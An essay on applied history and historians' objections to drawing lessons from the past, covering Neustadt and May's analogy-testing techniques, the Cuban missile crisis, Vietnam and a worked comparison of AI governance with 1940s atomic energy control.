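# Historians' objections to applied history and to drawing lessons from the past for AI governance

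## What applied history is and how it entered policy schools

Applied history is the study of past precedents and analogues to inform a present choice, usually one of public policy. An applied historian begins with a current predicament, such as a banking panic or a rival state's military build-up, and searches the historical record for anything relevant to it, whereas most historians begin with a past event or era and try to establish what happened and why. The political scientist Graham Allison and the historian Niall Ferguson drew this contrast in 2016 in the Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto*, which launched the present movement. The Belfer Center is a research centre for international affairs at Harvard's Kennedy School, which trains public officials. Allison and Ferguson suggested that applied history relates to mainstream history roughly as medicine relates to biochemistry,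 but they qualified the comparison by saying that doctors and biochemists respect each other, while policymakers and historians hold each other in contempt.

Public history is broader than applied history. Miller, reviewing Rebecca Conard's *Benjamin Shambaugh and the Intellectual Foundations of Public History*, describes public history as the study, use and presentation of history outside the classroom, including in museums, archives and heritage sites. A memo on the Cuban Missile Crisis for an official facing a nuclear standoff is applied history, whereas a museum exhibition on the crisis is public history. *And what Do You Do, Exactly?* (De Ridder, 2022) collects the competing definitions. Some scholars treat applied history as a branch of public history and others treat the two as equals, while a former president of the International Federation for Public History complained that applied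 historians were reinventing the wheel. The policy version of applied history is the most prominent in academic publications, and it has also produced a caricature of the applied historian as elitist and hungry for power.

Applied history relies mainly on two kinds of reasoning. One is historical analogy, which infers that because a present situation is like a past one in some respects, it will be like it in others. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. In 1938 Britain and France let Nazi Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in return for assurances of peace, which proved worthless. Critics of the Trump administration reasoned that if Washington let Russia keep eastern Ukraine, Russia's assurances would deserve no more trust than Germany's had. Both cases visibly involve a large state that seizes territory and promises to stop, and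 the critics inferred from this that Russia would not stop, which nobody can yet check.

A portable lesson is a rule or maxim taken from one past event and offered as guidance for different circumstances. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the financial crisis of 2008, drew from the Great Depression the lesson that policymakers must respond "forcefully, creatively, and decisively" to severe financial crises. Someone can apply that rule without knowing anything about 1929, which makes it both convenient and dangerous. Allison and Ferguson quote Bernanke's rule with approval in the Belfer Center manifesto. A few pages later they quote Henry Kissinger's view that history "teaches by analogy, not by maxims", without remarking on the tension. In November 2026, the web page of the Belfer Center's *Applied History Project* (2026) carried Mark Twain's warning on this point, that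 a cat that has sat on a hot stove-lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either.

### From Iowa to the Kennedy School

Benjamin Shambaugh, who headed the political science department at the University of Iowa from 1900 and the State Historical Society of Iowa from 1907, began to speak of "applied history" to colleagues in 1909. According to Miller, he meant that careful historical research could help officials and citizens find better solutions to current problems. He got the state to fund a programme that served as a research arm for the Iowa legislature. Visiting scholars and graduate students wrote monographs on roads, taxation and election policy, in a series that ran from 1912 to 1930. The series lost its funding in the Depression, and the term "applied history" went out of use in the United States until the 1970s.

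Applied history came back in two places at once. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh started a programme in applied history aimed at public policy, while the University of California, Santa Barbara, started one in "public historical studies" to prepare historians for work in government and business. According to De Ridder, the founder of the Californian programme "vehemently opposed" the name "applied history", and "public history" became the usual American term. In Germany, Heinrich Wolf had published six volumes under the heading "applied history" in support of antisemitic and pan-German nationalism, and German historians avoided the phrase for decades after 1945.

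The applied history taught in today's policy schools traces back to Ernest May, a historian of diplomacy at Harvard. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973), he argued that foreign policymakers constantly rely on beliefs about what history teaches and "ordinarily use history badly". In *What If We Are Wrong?*, Gavin (2021) retells two of May's cases. Franklin Roosevelt was so anxious to avoid Woodrow Wilson's mistakes after the First World War that he overrated the danger of a German and Japanese revival and underrated the Soviet one. In June 1950, American policy was to keep US forces out of any fighting in Korea. When North Korea invaded the South, Harry Truman and his advisers thought of the 1930s, dropped their earlier calculations in favour of what May called a "presumed historical maxim", and went to war. Gavin also notes that May wrongly predicted in the same book, "with highest confidence",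 that the coming decade would bring no new round of the Cold War. May's argument that officials reason carelessly from the past can still be true even if historians are no better at forecasting.

May's remedy was to teach a Kennedy School course called Uses of History with Richard Neustadt, a political scientist and authority on the American presidency. Accounts of when it began differ. May (2009), in *"Placing" Richard E. Neustadt*, remembered teaching it from the 1960s almost to the 1990s. According to the Harvard Kennedy School's own history of the subject, Allison, then the dean, brought May to the school in the late 1970s, when its curriculum consisted of economics, statistics and political science. The course's modest premise was that officials will compare current problems to Vietnam or the Depression whatever anyone tells them, and that most know only a few episodes to draw on, so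 the useful thing is to make them notice the reflex and check it.

The course became a book, *Thinking in Time* (1986), with a set of techniques for testing an analogy before acting on it. Kirkus Reviews called it the most audacious book of the year because Neustadt and May addressed it to "those who govern". They built it around a few successes and a larger number of disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion, the escalation in Vietnam and the Ford administration's plan to vaccinate the country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they concluded that debate in a new situation too often jumped straight to what to do.

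*Reasoning from History*, a surviving syllabus by May, Neustadt and Zelikow (1996), gives a good idea of what students did. The course opened with a television documentary on why the United States bombed Hiroshima, followed by readings from historians who disagreed about it. Students then studied the 1963 killing of Ngo Dinh Diem, the president of South Vietnam. They read the government documents, then the testimony of three people involved, and wrote three pages on who was responsible. In the final exercise, they used past changes of administration to advise whoever won the 1996 presidential election on the transition. In one November class, the founders of applied history at Harvard had students consider the main objection to it, that no one can draw general lessons if no two historical events are ever comparable.

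Despite this, history remained a small presence at the Harvard Kennedy School for a long time. At one point after May's death, Alex Keyssar was its only senior historian. Several more arrived in the 2010s, but Keyssar attributed this to open searches in which a historian happened to be the best candidate.

### The manifesto and its council of historians

Allison and Ferguson wanted something larger. In their manifesto, which is separate from Jo Guldi and David Armitage's *The History Manifesto* (2014), they claimed that American foreign policy suffered from a "history deficit": the people who make the key decisions "know alarmingly little" about other countries' pasts or their own. Their examples came from both parties. George W. Bush invaded Iraq in 2003 without appearing to grasp the difference between Sunni and Shiite Muslims, or what it would mean to replace a Sunni regime with an elected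 government in a Shiite-majority country. In January 2014, less than two months before Russia annexed Crimea, Barack Obama told an interviewer, "I don't really even need George Kennan right now", referring to the diplomat and historian of the early Cold War.

Allison and Ferguson proposed a White House Council of Historical Advisers, modeled on the Council of Economic Advisers. They urged the 2016 presidential candidates to promise one, and noted that eminent historians had made similar proposals to Carter and Reagan. The council would answer the president's questions, such as whether anything like the terrorist group ISIS had existed before, how China's leaders understand Chinese history, and what would have happened if Obama had enforced his "red line" against the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons. For the ISIS question, Allison and Ferguson had a starting list of 50 brutal, fanatical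 movements, including the Bolsheviks. As an example of the work the council could do, they offered Allison's Thucydides Trap, a study of 16 cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one.

Allison and Ferguson's diagnosis is more convincing than their proposed remedy, an advisory council of historians. By their own account, Bush did not heed warnings that a Shiite government in Baghdad would lean towards Iran, and it is hard to see why he would have heeded another from historians. Their strongest evidence is the financial crisis of 2008. Bernanke had studied the Great Depression seriously and acted on what he knew. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, two Harvard economists with a database of 350 financial crises over eight centuries, warned that growth could stay weak for at least five to seven more years, when others expected a quick rebound. That was a real success for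 historical reasoning, but Bernanke was in charge and didn't have to persuade a president to listen to him. His case supports giving powerful jobs to people who know the relevant history, and only indirectly supports an advisory council.

British historians had made much the same proposal nine years earlier. Historians at Cambridge and London founded a network called History & Policy in 2002 to put academics in touch with officials and journalists. For its official launch, the network issued its *Call for government to appoint Chief Historical Adviser* (2007), in which David Cannadine asked for a historical adviser in each government department and a chief adviser over them all. His colleague Pat Thane gave an example of what such advisers might do. People often blamed boys' poor results at school on family breakdown and a lack of male role models, but British governments had worried about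 boys' results since at least the middle of the nineteenth century, when divorce was rare. That explanation was therefore probably wrong, and officials could look instead at how schools teach boys. Thane's example uses history to correct a false belief about what is new, without drawing an analogy or a lesson from the past.

An early worry about Cannadine's proposal was historians' independence. The Independent's editorial *History lessons* welcomed the idea as long as it did not bring back "the court historian". Twelve years later, the chief executive of the British Academy (2019) was still asking for a chief historical adviser in every government department. The Foreign Office does employ a Chief Historian, but Prospect's *Why every government department needs a resident historian* complains that the Chief Historian's office avoids giving policy advice.

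### The movement in 2026

The Belfer Center's *Applied History Network Newsletter* (2026) for July was addressed to more than 600 people at 70 institutions. King's College London was due to offer its first applied history course that autumn, on the uses and abuses of history in policymaking. The number of recipients indicates interest in the field but is weak evidence of its influence. The newsletter's editors also define the field broadly, and include an essay in which the presidents of Finland and Germany propose the Helsinki Final Act, a Cold War agreement between the two blocs, as a guide for peace talks in the Middle East.

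For the manifesto's tenth anniversary in the spring of 2026, the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, held a webinar with Harvard at which the founders reviewed their progress. Allison counted a dozen major centres and said applied historians need only do as well as the Council of Economic Advisers, which he said does not predict the future very well. Ferguson made a much stronger claim, that "applied history actually works", and offered as proof eight episodes from Greenmantle, the advisory firm he founded in 2011. By his account the firm warned clients of a pandemic in January 2020 and of inflation in early 2021. It wrongly expected a recession in 2023, and in 2026 it did not expect the Strait of Hormuz to stay closed for as long as it did. Greenmantle grades its predictions every year and aims for 66 to 75 per cent correct. Most pundits don't check their own predictions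 this carefully, but the reports are private and Ferguson picked the eight episodes, so outsiders can't tell how hard the predictions were or how much of the success came from history. He also conceded that governments do not yet use the method unless they come and ask.

Other speakers at the Hoover Institution event had reservations about parts of the programme. John Bew, a historian who advised British prime ministers from 2019, said he had never been happy with the idea of a council. He thought officials wanted historical knowledge but had too little supplied to them. When he asked the Ministry of Defence for a copy of a defence review from the late 1990s, it took about six weeks to find one. Philip Zelikow, who had taught the 1996 course with May and Neustadt, objected to the stress on forecasting because he thought the point of policy was to change the future. He added that the history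 of the case at hand is usually worth more than the history of a similar case. The American and Mexican governments, he said, were repeating a strategy of going after cartel leaders that had failed between 2006 and 2012, and few Americans remembered the first attempt. If Zelikow is right, the most valuable part of applied history is knowing what one's own government has already tried, and the search for analogues with which the manifesto opens matters less.

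Researchers on AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that should steer artificial intelligence, mostly do not have that option because the technology is new and has a short history. Governments have to make decisions with little direct evidence about what advanced systems will do or which rules would work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats historical comparison as one way to fill gaps in the evidence, and draws on internet governance, consumer products and energy policy. It also cautions that AI companies do not necessarily share the motives of the oil and tobacco firms in its examples. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power are another common source of comparisons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 studies that use them, and warns that the most relevant analogy might change faster than researchers can study it.

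Historians have several objections to this way of using the past. People act in a context, the political, social, economic and intellectual conditions of their time, and a lesson taken from one context may not hold in another. Outcomes are often contingent, meaning they depended on events or choices that could easily have gone otherwise, so one such outcome is weak evidence of what will happen next time. Researchers can count many cases instead of arguing from one, but they then have to decide what qualifies as a case. Presentism, reading the past through the concepts, values or knowledge of the present, can lead people to blame past actors for ignoring options they never had. Whig history presents the past as progress towards the present, which makes the winners look destined to win. A historian who works for policymakers may come to ask only the questions those policymakers want answered.

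## How applied historians test an analogy

Neustadt and May wrote *Thinking in Time* for officials who have very little time, and for their staff. They say John F. Kennedy and his main advisers never spent more than forty-five minutes at a stretch on the plan for the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Their techniques are therefore short, and several consist of writing a list before anyone asks what to do.

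### The steps

Staff first sort their information into what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. This should show what has changed, which is usually why a decision is needed. If the earlier situation was tolerable, one sensible objective is to restore it.

Next they list the likenesses and differences between then and now for each analogy in use. The New York Review of Books' review of the book discusses Truman's comparison of Korea with the 1930s, when the League of Nations had failed to reverse acts of aggression. Neustadt and May supported his decision to defend the South. But by Truman's own analogy, American troops had completed their task once they had driven the invaders back over the border. He sent them on into the North, China entered the war, and its army pushed them back to the 38th parallel, roughly where the fighting had begun. Writing out the likenesses and differences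 might have made Truman notice that he was going well beyond what he thought the League should have done. He was also motivated by Republican accusations of "losing" China, which the lists would not have addressed.

May's rule of thumb, repeated in the Belfer Center manifesto, was that anyone who cannot list at least three similarities and three differences between the two cases should consult a historian.

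The staff also draw a timeline of the issue, going back as far as they can. They fill it in by asking who, what, when and where, and then how and why. Neustadt and May's "Goldberg Rule" is to ask "what's the story?" before "what's the problem?" Their best example is from the summer of 1979, when a senator told Jimmy Carter of rumours that Soviet combat troops were in Cuba. Satellite photographs confirmed the rumours, another senator demanded that the troops leave, and a crisis followed. Nobody asked when the troops had arrived. They had almost certainly been there since 1962, when Kennedy asked Moscow to remove them, Moscow refused, and he let the matter drop. By the time Carter's officials worked this out, opponents of SALT II, an arms control treaty then before the Senate, had spent months using the affair against it. Carter gave up on the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.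 A timeline showing when the troops arrived could have prevented the episode without any analogy. This gives some support to Zelikow's view that the history of the issue itself is more useful than the history of a similar case.

The staff turn to options, and the presumptions behind them, only after that. Neustadt took two techniques for this from the swine flu affair of 1976, when health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. At an advisory meeting that March, a public health professor named Russell Alexander asked, in effect, what evidence would make the group change its mind. The group never answered, but "Alexander's question" became a standard part of the method. Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, in the *Reflections* chapter of their 1978 study of the affair, thought an answer would have been very useful, because officials had tied together two decisions with different deadlines.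 Manufacturers had to start making the vaccine quickly, but the government could have stockpiled it and waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before anyone was injected.

The other technique is to put odds on outcomes. If one expert gives a pandemic a 2 per cent chance and another gives it 20, they have to explain their numbers to each other, which reveals their assumptions. The doctors advising Ford thought giving odds was unprofessional. They told him that a pandemic was a "strong possibility" with probability "unknown". That left him with no grounds for changing course when months passed without a pandemic.

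Finally, "placement" sets a person's life, or an organisation's past, against a timeline of public events to improve on a stereotype. *Thinking in Time* compares Frances Perkins, Franklin Roosevelt's labour secretary, with Mary Anderson, who ran the Women's Bureau in Perkins's department. They did not get on, although an outsider might have expected two women working on labour questions to be allies. Their backgrounds suggest why, since Perkins was upper class and Anderson working class. A reader's guide to the book, *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015), notes that Neustadt and May regarded placement as only a more refined kind of stereotyping. It also mentions that the former students they surveyed found placing organisations the most useful technique. For example, the CIA makes more sense to someone who knows that it began as several separate groups under one name.

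### AI and atomic energy in two columns

Suppose a government is deciding whether to seek an international authority over advanced AI. Someone points out that in 1946 the United States proposed placing atomic energy under such an authority, an arrangement then called "international control."

The staff first list what is known, unclear and presumed. They know that private companies build the leading AI systems and depend on advanced chips from a handful of manufacturers. It is unclear how long any country's lead will last. The staff presume that a lead in AI would bring decisive military power, and that inspectors could detect a secret attempt to train a powerful system. An adviser could usefully ask Alexander's question about both presumptions. The staff then write "AI now is like atomic energy in 1945" at the top of a page and draw a line down the middle.

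| Similar | Different |
|---|---|
| The United States was ahead, and nobody knew for how long. Estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb ran from a few years to about twenty. | Only the United States had the bomb. Companies in several countries, including China, have advanced AI. |
| Some of the scientists who built the technology warned of an arms race. | Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the bomb could do. Experts still disagree about the worst that AI could do. |
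| Officials hoped for large civilian benefits and feared military uses. | The American government owned its atomic project. Private companies own the leading AI systems and sell access to the public. |
| The technology depended on something scarce: uranium then, advanced chips now. | Every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. Anyone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it at almost no cost. |
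| Washington distrusted its main rival, the Soviet Union then and China now. | A bomb has one use. The same AI system can write software, tutor a child or help someone attack a computer network. |

The planners of 1946 wanted the new authority to control uranium mines and the plants that processed the ore. The fourth row suggests that chips might play the part of uranium, but the comparison could fail because counting chips does nothing about a model that someone has already trained and copied. The exercise is worth half an hour because an official who had only heard that "AI is the new atom bomb" could then ask an engineer whether controlling chips would still work after a model has been copied.

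However, the method provides no way to judge how much the fourth row matters. It may matter more than all the others together for a treaty that relies on inspection, but for a government considering whether to build its own AI laboratory, the row about ownership matters much more and the row about copying hardly at all. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *History and Foreign Policy* points out that the differences between two historical situations almost always outnumber the similarities, so simply counting them would lead historians to reject nearly every analogy. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe offer further differences in their study of the 1940s plans for international control, but adding these to the right-hand column would not show how much the differences matter.

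The wording of an entry can also decide its column. America's position in 1945 appears in both columns of the table, as a lead among the likenesses and as a monopoly among the differences. The choice of year can also change the result. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so a comparison with atomic energy in 1950 would no longer list the monopoly as a difference, and the analogy would look much closer.

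The comparison passes May's test easily, with five entries on each side. But the test only measures whether someone knows enough about both cases to discuss them, so a poor analogy can pass as easily as a good one. The worked example in the Belfer Center manifesto has a similar gap. One of its two authors compared relations between the United States and China with Europe in 1914, and found seven similarities and seven differences. He concluded that war within a decade was likelier than he had thought, but still unlikely. That may be right, but an even split does not lead to that conclusion, so he must have weighed the entries by some judgement not shown in the lists.

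The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay recommends comparing the present with two to four past episodes, so that no single one dominates the analysis. For AI, those might include electricity or the early internet. This should help, although it also gives the official more comparisons to weigh.

### The missile crisis as a success story

Neustadt and May open their book with the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building launch sites for nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he gathered a group of advisers that became known as ExComm. They began in the usual way, spending most of the first day on which targets to bomb, and Kennedy ended the first meeting with "We're going to take out these missiles." They referred to the past mainly in shorthand. "Suez" stood for the theory that Moscow wanted to distract the West, as the Suez crisis had in 1956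 while Soviet tanks crushed a revolution in Hungary.

Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, then argued that a surprise air strike would be "a Pearl Harbor in reverse". Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who favoured the strike, thought the comparison silly. Japan had attacked without provocation or warning, thousands of miles from its own shores. The Soviet Union had put missiles ninety miles from the United States while denying it, and the Monroe Doctrine had been warning foreign powers off the hemisphere for about 140 years. These are all good entries for the "different" column, but listing them worked against Acheson because it let everyone see the likeness that remained, an attack without warning. Robert Kennedy replied that a sneak attack was not in the country's traditions. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, later recalled that he turned against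 a strike without warning at that moment.

*Pearl Harbor In Reverse* (Tierney, 2007) treats the comparison as a moral analogy, which helps to explain why one likeness could outweigh so many differences. Robert Kennedy was using Pearl Harbor to say what kind of act the strike would be, not to predict whether it would work.

Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, a reply to the historian Joseph Stieb's warning against lessons from history, calls the crisis the book's "salient success story". He also notes that Neustadt and May did not codify their methods for another quarter-century. ExComm was therefore not following their method. Neustadt and May looked at a crisis that had ended well, picked out habits they admired and recommended them. This is a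 good way to find a hypothesis but doesn't test it. A test would also need cases in which officials examined their analogies carefully and things still went wrong. Garzon (2023), in *Book Review of Thinking Time*, reports a related complaint by the political scientist Margaret Jane Wyszomirski that the book never compares its cases systematically.

Neustadt and May's own chapter contains other possible explanations. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, already preferred a blockade by the first evening, before Acheson and Robert Kennedy argued, and the president probably came round to it early too. The advisers also had almost a week to deliberate because they kept the secret. Neustadt and May think the president would almost surely have ordered an air strike if he had acted in the first two days, so the delay may have mattered more than anything the advisers said about history. The blockade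 did not settle the crisis either. By the second weekend the president was again considering what to bomb, and then Khrushchev gave way. Neustadt and May concede that perhaps only Moscow's decisions mattered, though they suspect that American ones did too.

The sources are another problem. Neustadt and May had recordings of only ExComm's first meetings. For the following days they relied on memoranda and the recollections of participants, who had a reputation to protect. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* traces the story of masterly crisis management to books by Kennedy's aides and his brother, and finds some of it knowingly deceptive. Historians have since moved towards the view that the crisis was what Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, describes as a dangerous draw, which owed a good deal to miscalculation,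 last-minute compromise and luck. Kennedy also knew the issue's history less well than the success story suggests. He told his advisers that the Soviet move was as if the United States had started putting missiles in Turkey, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pointed out that the United States had done so.

Dobbs's *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that the crisis is worth studying as the best-documented case of a president making decisions in extreme national danger. The crisis shows that people under great pressure can examine an analogy and change their minds, as Dillon did, but it is much harder to tell whether that improved the outcome.

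### Vietnam, where the challenges failed

In 1965 Lyndon Johnson's advisers also examined their analogies, and he still took the United States into a disastrous war. Bundy sent him a nine-page memorandum on whether France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a useful comparison. Bundy found almost no similarities and many differences. For instance, France had fought to keep a colony, under unstable governments and with little support at home, whereas Johnson had just won an election easily.

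The review in The New York Review of Books explains that this comparison was flawed because Bundy was arguing a case and picked 1954, when France was close to defeat. Had he picked 1950 or 1951, before France had committed half a million men, the two countries would have looked more alike. He also failed to ask whether America in 1968 might come to resemble France in 1954, which in important respects it did. Bundy had technically carried out the likenesses-and-differences exercise. May's rule might have caught him because he had so few likenesses, but a clever adviser can always find three likenesses.

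Others challenged the analogies. Johnson took from Korea the lesson that one should be firm and not fear using force, but George Ball, an undersecretary of state, thought the lesson was to avoid long, limited wars. Vice-President Hubert Humphrey warned that opposition at home would grow as the fighting dragged on, but neither he nor Ball changed the policy.

*Analogies at War* (Khong 1992) uses these decisions to argue that leaders reason with analogies and don't only use them to justify themselves. Analogies help leaders define the situation, judge the stakes and estimate which options are likely to work. In Khong's account, the Korean analogy influenced the 1965 choice most. It suggested that American troops could stop a communist takeover, but that too heavy an attack on the North might bring in China, as in 1950. A gradual build-up therefore looked acceptable, while withdrawal and all-out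 attack did not. Poor analogies survived criticism because people tend to interpret new evidence through the comparison they already have in mind. If Khong is right, listing the differences between two cases will often come too late, after the analogy has shaped which differences seem important.

Analogies also help leaders win over the public. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) report three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans, in which a president justified a foreign policy with or without a historical analogy. The analogy raised the share of respondents who thought he had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points on average. It worked better than an appeal to gut feeling and about as well as other reasoned justifications. A president thus has a motive to keep using an analogy even after his staff have found flaws in it.

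### Whether the techniques improve decisions

Forty years after *Thinking in Time*, no published experiment appears to have tested whether training in its techniques improves decisions. The survey of former students measured what they liked. *Moshik Temkin's Assertions about the Limits of Analogical-Historical Reasoning* (2017), a blog post from within the profession, admits that the general claim that thinking historically improves decisions rests on anecdotes and the testimony of successful people. The post mentions an experiment, published by Thomas Gilovich in 1981, in which exposure to historical analogies changed people's decisions, but Gilovich did not try to measure whether the decisions got better.

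The closest evidence comes from forecasting. Green's *Structured analogies in forecasting* sets out a procedure in which experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each is to the present case, and match each past outcome to a possible outcome now. An administrator then works out the forecast. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested this on eight conflicts. Experts who did not use the procedure predicted the decisions correctly 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while those who used it were right 46 per cent of the time. The figure was 60 per cent for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, though they may have known more to begin with. Experts who worked together were no more accurate than those who worked alone.

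This is encouraging for applied history, but Green's method differs from Neustadt and May's in an important way. Green's experts rated similarity, and someone else turned the ratings into a forecast by a set procedure. *Thinking in Time* leaves that step to the official's judgement. It is also easier to score a prediction of what the parties to a conflict will do than to judge whether an official decided well.

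Short training can also improve forecasts. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, gave some participants in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments less than an hour's training in avoiding common errors of judgement. The training improved their accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over a control group. The scoring required everyone to state probabilities, as Neustadt wanted Ford's doctors to do, but the training was not a course in the uses of history.

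Historians could gather better evidence than anyone now has on whether Neustadt and May's techniques work. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tournaments in which organisers give historians the background to newly released archival documents and ask them to predict what the documents contain. The answers already exist, so nobody has to wait years for the results. Organisers could teach the techniques to a randomly chosen half of the participants and see whether that half predicted better. This would still test judgements about the past rather than decisions in office.

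## Context, contingency and whether lessons can travel

Neustadt and May's techniques assume that a past case, if officials choose and check it carefully, can guide a present decision. Many historians doubt this. Joseph Stieb teaches future strategists at the US Naval War College, and jokes that his employer may wonder why it hired a historian who warns them against lessons from history. Stieb (2024), in *History Has No Lessons for You*, argues against portable lessons. He doesn't number his premises, but his central argument runs roughly like this:

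1. The outcome of a past event depended on its context and on contingencies.
2. A lesson from that event holds in a new case only if the conditions that produced the outcome are present again.
3. Policymakers can rarely know whether they are.
4. Lessons from single events are therefore unreliable guides.

Context and contingency cause different problems. Context always changes. The world of 1989 was unlike the world of 1648, and the world of 2050 will be unlike today's. But someone with enough time can at least study two cases and look for the differences. Contingency is harder to deal with. Stieb uses the definition of the Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis, who calls contingencies "phenomena that do not form patterns".

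Stieb illustrates this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Part of the explanation is context, such as the lack of any rival to American power after the Cold War. But the war also depended on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which depended on 19 hijackers carrying out their plan, on failures of American intelligence and on a good deal of luck. Al-Qaeda's rise depended on splits among jihadists and on the defeat of militant groups in Egypt and Algeria in the 1990s. If the hijackers had been less lucky, the same context might not have led to a war from which to draw lessons.

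### Lessons that misled

Stieb's first example of a misapplied lesson is the "surge" of 2007, when George W. Bush sent extra troops to Iraq under a counter-insurgency strategy, which meant protecting the population and winning it over as well as fighting the insurgents. Violence fell a great deal. David Petraeus, the general in command, and other supporters used this partial success to argue for counter-insurgency in Afghanistan. But Iraq was a fairly modern society with an urban insurgency, whereas Afghanistan had scattered rural fighters, a border the Taliban could cross to safety, and a much weaker central government. The results in Iraq also depended on the "Sunni awakening", in which Sunni communities turned against al-Qaeda at about the same time. Without it, Stieb thinks, the troops might have improved security for a while, but they would not have made the gains last.

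Supporters of counter-insurgency also read older history selectively. John Nagl and others held up the British campaign against communist guerrillas in Malaya, which began in 1948, as a model for the war on terror. But most of those guerrillas came from Malaya's Chinese minority, so the British could isolate them from the Malay majority. Few later insurgencies offered that advantage. Opponents were no more careful. Some attributed the surge's success to paying off insurgents. The historian Douglas Porch accused counter-insurgency theorists of ignoring politics, though Stieb says they talk about it endlessly.

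People can draw opposing lessons from the same event. Lawfare's *Rethinking the "Lessons" of the First World War* describes two popular readings of 1914. In one, Europe's leaders were "sleepwalkers", unusually incompetent and out of their depth. In the other, the years before 1914 were so similar to the present that war is now more likely, or even inevitable. The first reading gives much more reason than the second to hope that competent leaders will keep the peace.

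Munich and Vietnam pulled American policy in opposite directions for decades. American leaders concluded from the failure to stop Hitler in 1938 that dictators exploit weakness and that it is better to strike them early. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, pressed this lesson on Lyndon Johnson in 1965: "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" The war that followed produced the competing lesson that the United States should not send half a million troops to prop up a failing dictatorship in a place of minor importance. When Saddam Hussein's Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, both lessons seemed to apply. Opponents of a war saw another Vietnam, while President George H. W. Bush saw Saddam as another Hitler. Stieb concludes that each lesson had some truth in it, which made the pair mostly useless.

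He also thinks Bush was right to fight, and would have been right without the comparison. But Bush wanted a limited war to free Kuwait, and talk of a new Hitler did subtler harm by leading Americans to expect more. They were disappointed when Saddam stayed in power, and their disappointment affected American policy towards Iraq for the next ten years. A bad analogy can distort what people expect from a decision even when the decision is good.

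Stieb next draws on psychology. People reason from whatever is freshest in their memory (recency bias) and whatever is most vivid (the availability heuristic), and he thinks looking for lessons makes both habits worse. After 11 September, the Bush administration and most other Americans overestimated the chance of a catastrophic terrorist attack with weapons of mass destruction, which contributed to the invasion of Iraq. Stieb worries that the failures of the war on terror are now distorting judgment in the opposite direction. Advocates of a humbler foreign policy may be right about those failures, but they can learn little from them about what would happen to Taiwan or Ukraine if American forces went home.

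Stieb's last objection is that a specific lesson is of little use in a new case, because the details will differ, while a lesson general enough to fit many cases is usually banal. If the lessons of the Iraq War are to avoid invading countries that have not attacked you, and to make a plan if you do, nobody needs to study history to learn them. He compares them with Barack Obama's foreign policy maxim, "Don't do stupid shit". Trite lessons can even do harm, because students may conclude that past leaders were simply stupid and that they themselves would never make such mistakes.

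### Which conditions have to recur

If a lesson applied only when every condition of the original event recurred, nobody could learn from experience of any kind. No two patients are identical, but doctors still learn from one how to treat the next because they have some idea of which differences affect how a drug works. For a lesson to apply, only the conditions that allowed the original action to have its effect need to recur.

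Stieb's own examples work this way. He explains British success in Malaya partly by the guerrillas' ethnic isolation, which suggests the lesson that counter-insurgency has a better chance where the insurgents come from a small and distinct group. The Taliban drew mainly on the Pashtuns, Afghanistan's largest ethnic group, so an official who applied this lesson would have concluded that Malaya was a poor model for Afghanistan. The official would have avoided the mistake by taking a more careful lesson from Malaya, without giving up on lessons altogether.

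One case rarely shows which conditions mattered. In Iraq, the extra troops, the new tactics, the Sunni awakening and the payments to insurgents all came at around the same time. People still disagree about how much each contributed, and nobody can rerun 2007 without the awakening to find out. Linn and Donlon (2023), a military historian and a US Marine Corps officer, raise the same problem about Germany's defeat of France in 1940, a favourite source of lessons about innovation in war. They ask whether the Germans even knew they were practising "blitzkrieg", and whether they would have won without French and British incompetence. This objection seems to me stronger than the one in Stieb's third premise, because an official can often find out whether a given condition is present in the new case but is much less likely to know which conditions to look for.

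Contingency makes a single event weak evidence for a lesson, but still evidence. Suppose an official believes that a strategy works either 70 per cent of the time or 30 per cent of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. One success should raise her confidence in the higher figure from 50 to 70 per cent, and a second should raise it to about 84 per cent. This holds only if the cases are alike in the ways that matter and she did not pick them for their outcomes. If she went looking for a success, as Nagl's critics say he did with Malaya, finding one should hardly change her mind, because she could have found one whichever figure was right.

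Gaddis's definition also allows for this, because whether something forms a pattern depends on how one describes it. Nobody can predict a particular car crash, but insurers predict the yearly number of crashes well enough to make a profit. Contingency is therefore a strong objection to a confident forecast of how one war will end, but a weaker objection to a claim about how wars of that kind usually go.

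Lessons can also fall between the specific and the banal. Ben Bernanke knew from his research on the Great Depression that central banks had made it far worse by failing to supply money to the financial system in the early 1930s. That lesson identifies a situation, an action and a mechanism, yet it applies to more than one crisis. It was not banal, since the central bankers of the 1930s had done otherwise. However, Bernanke could also draw on economic theory and the records of other banking panics, and panics probably resemble one another more than wars do. Stieb's dilemma is therefore more serious for grand strategy than for finance.

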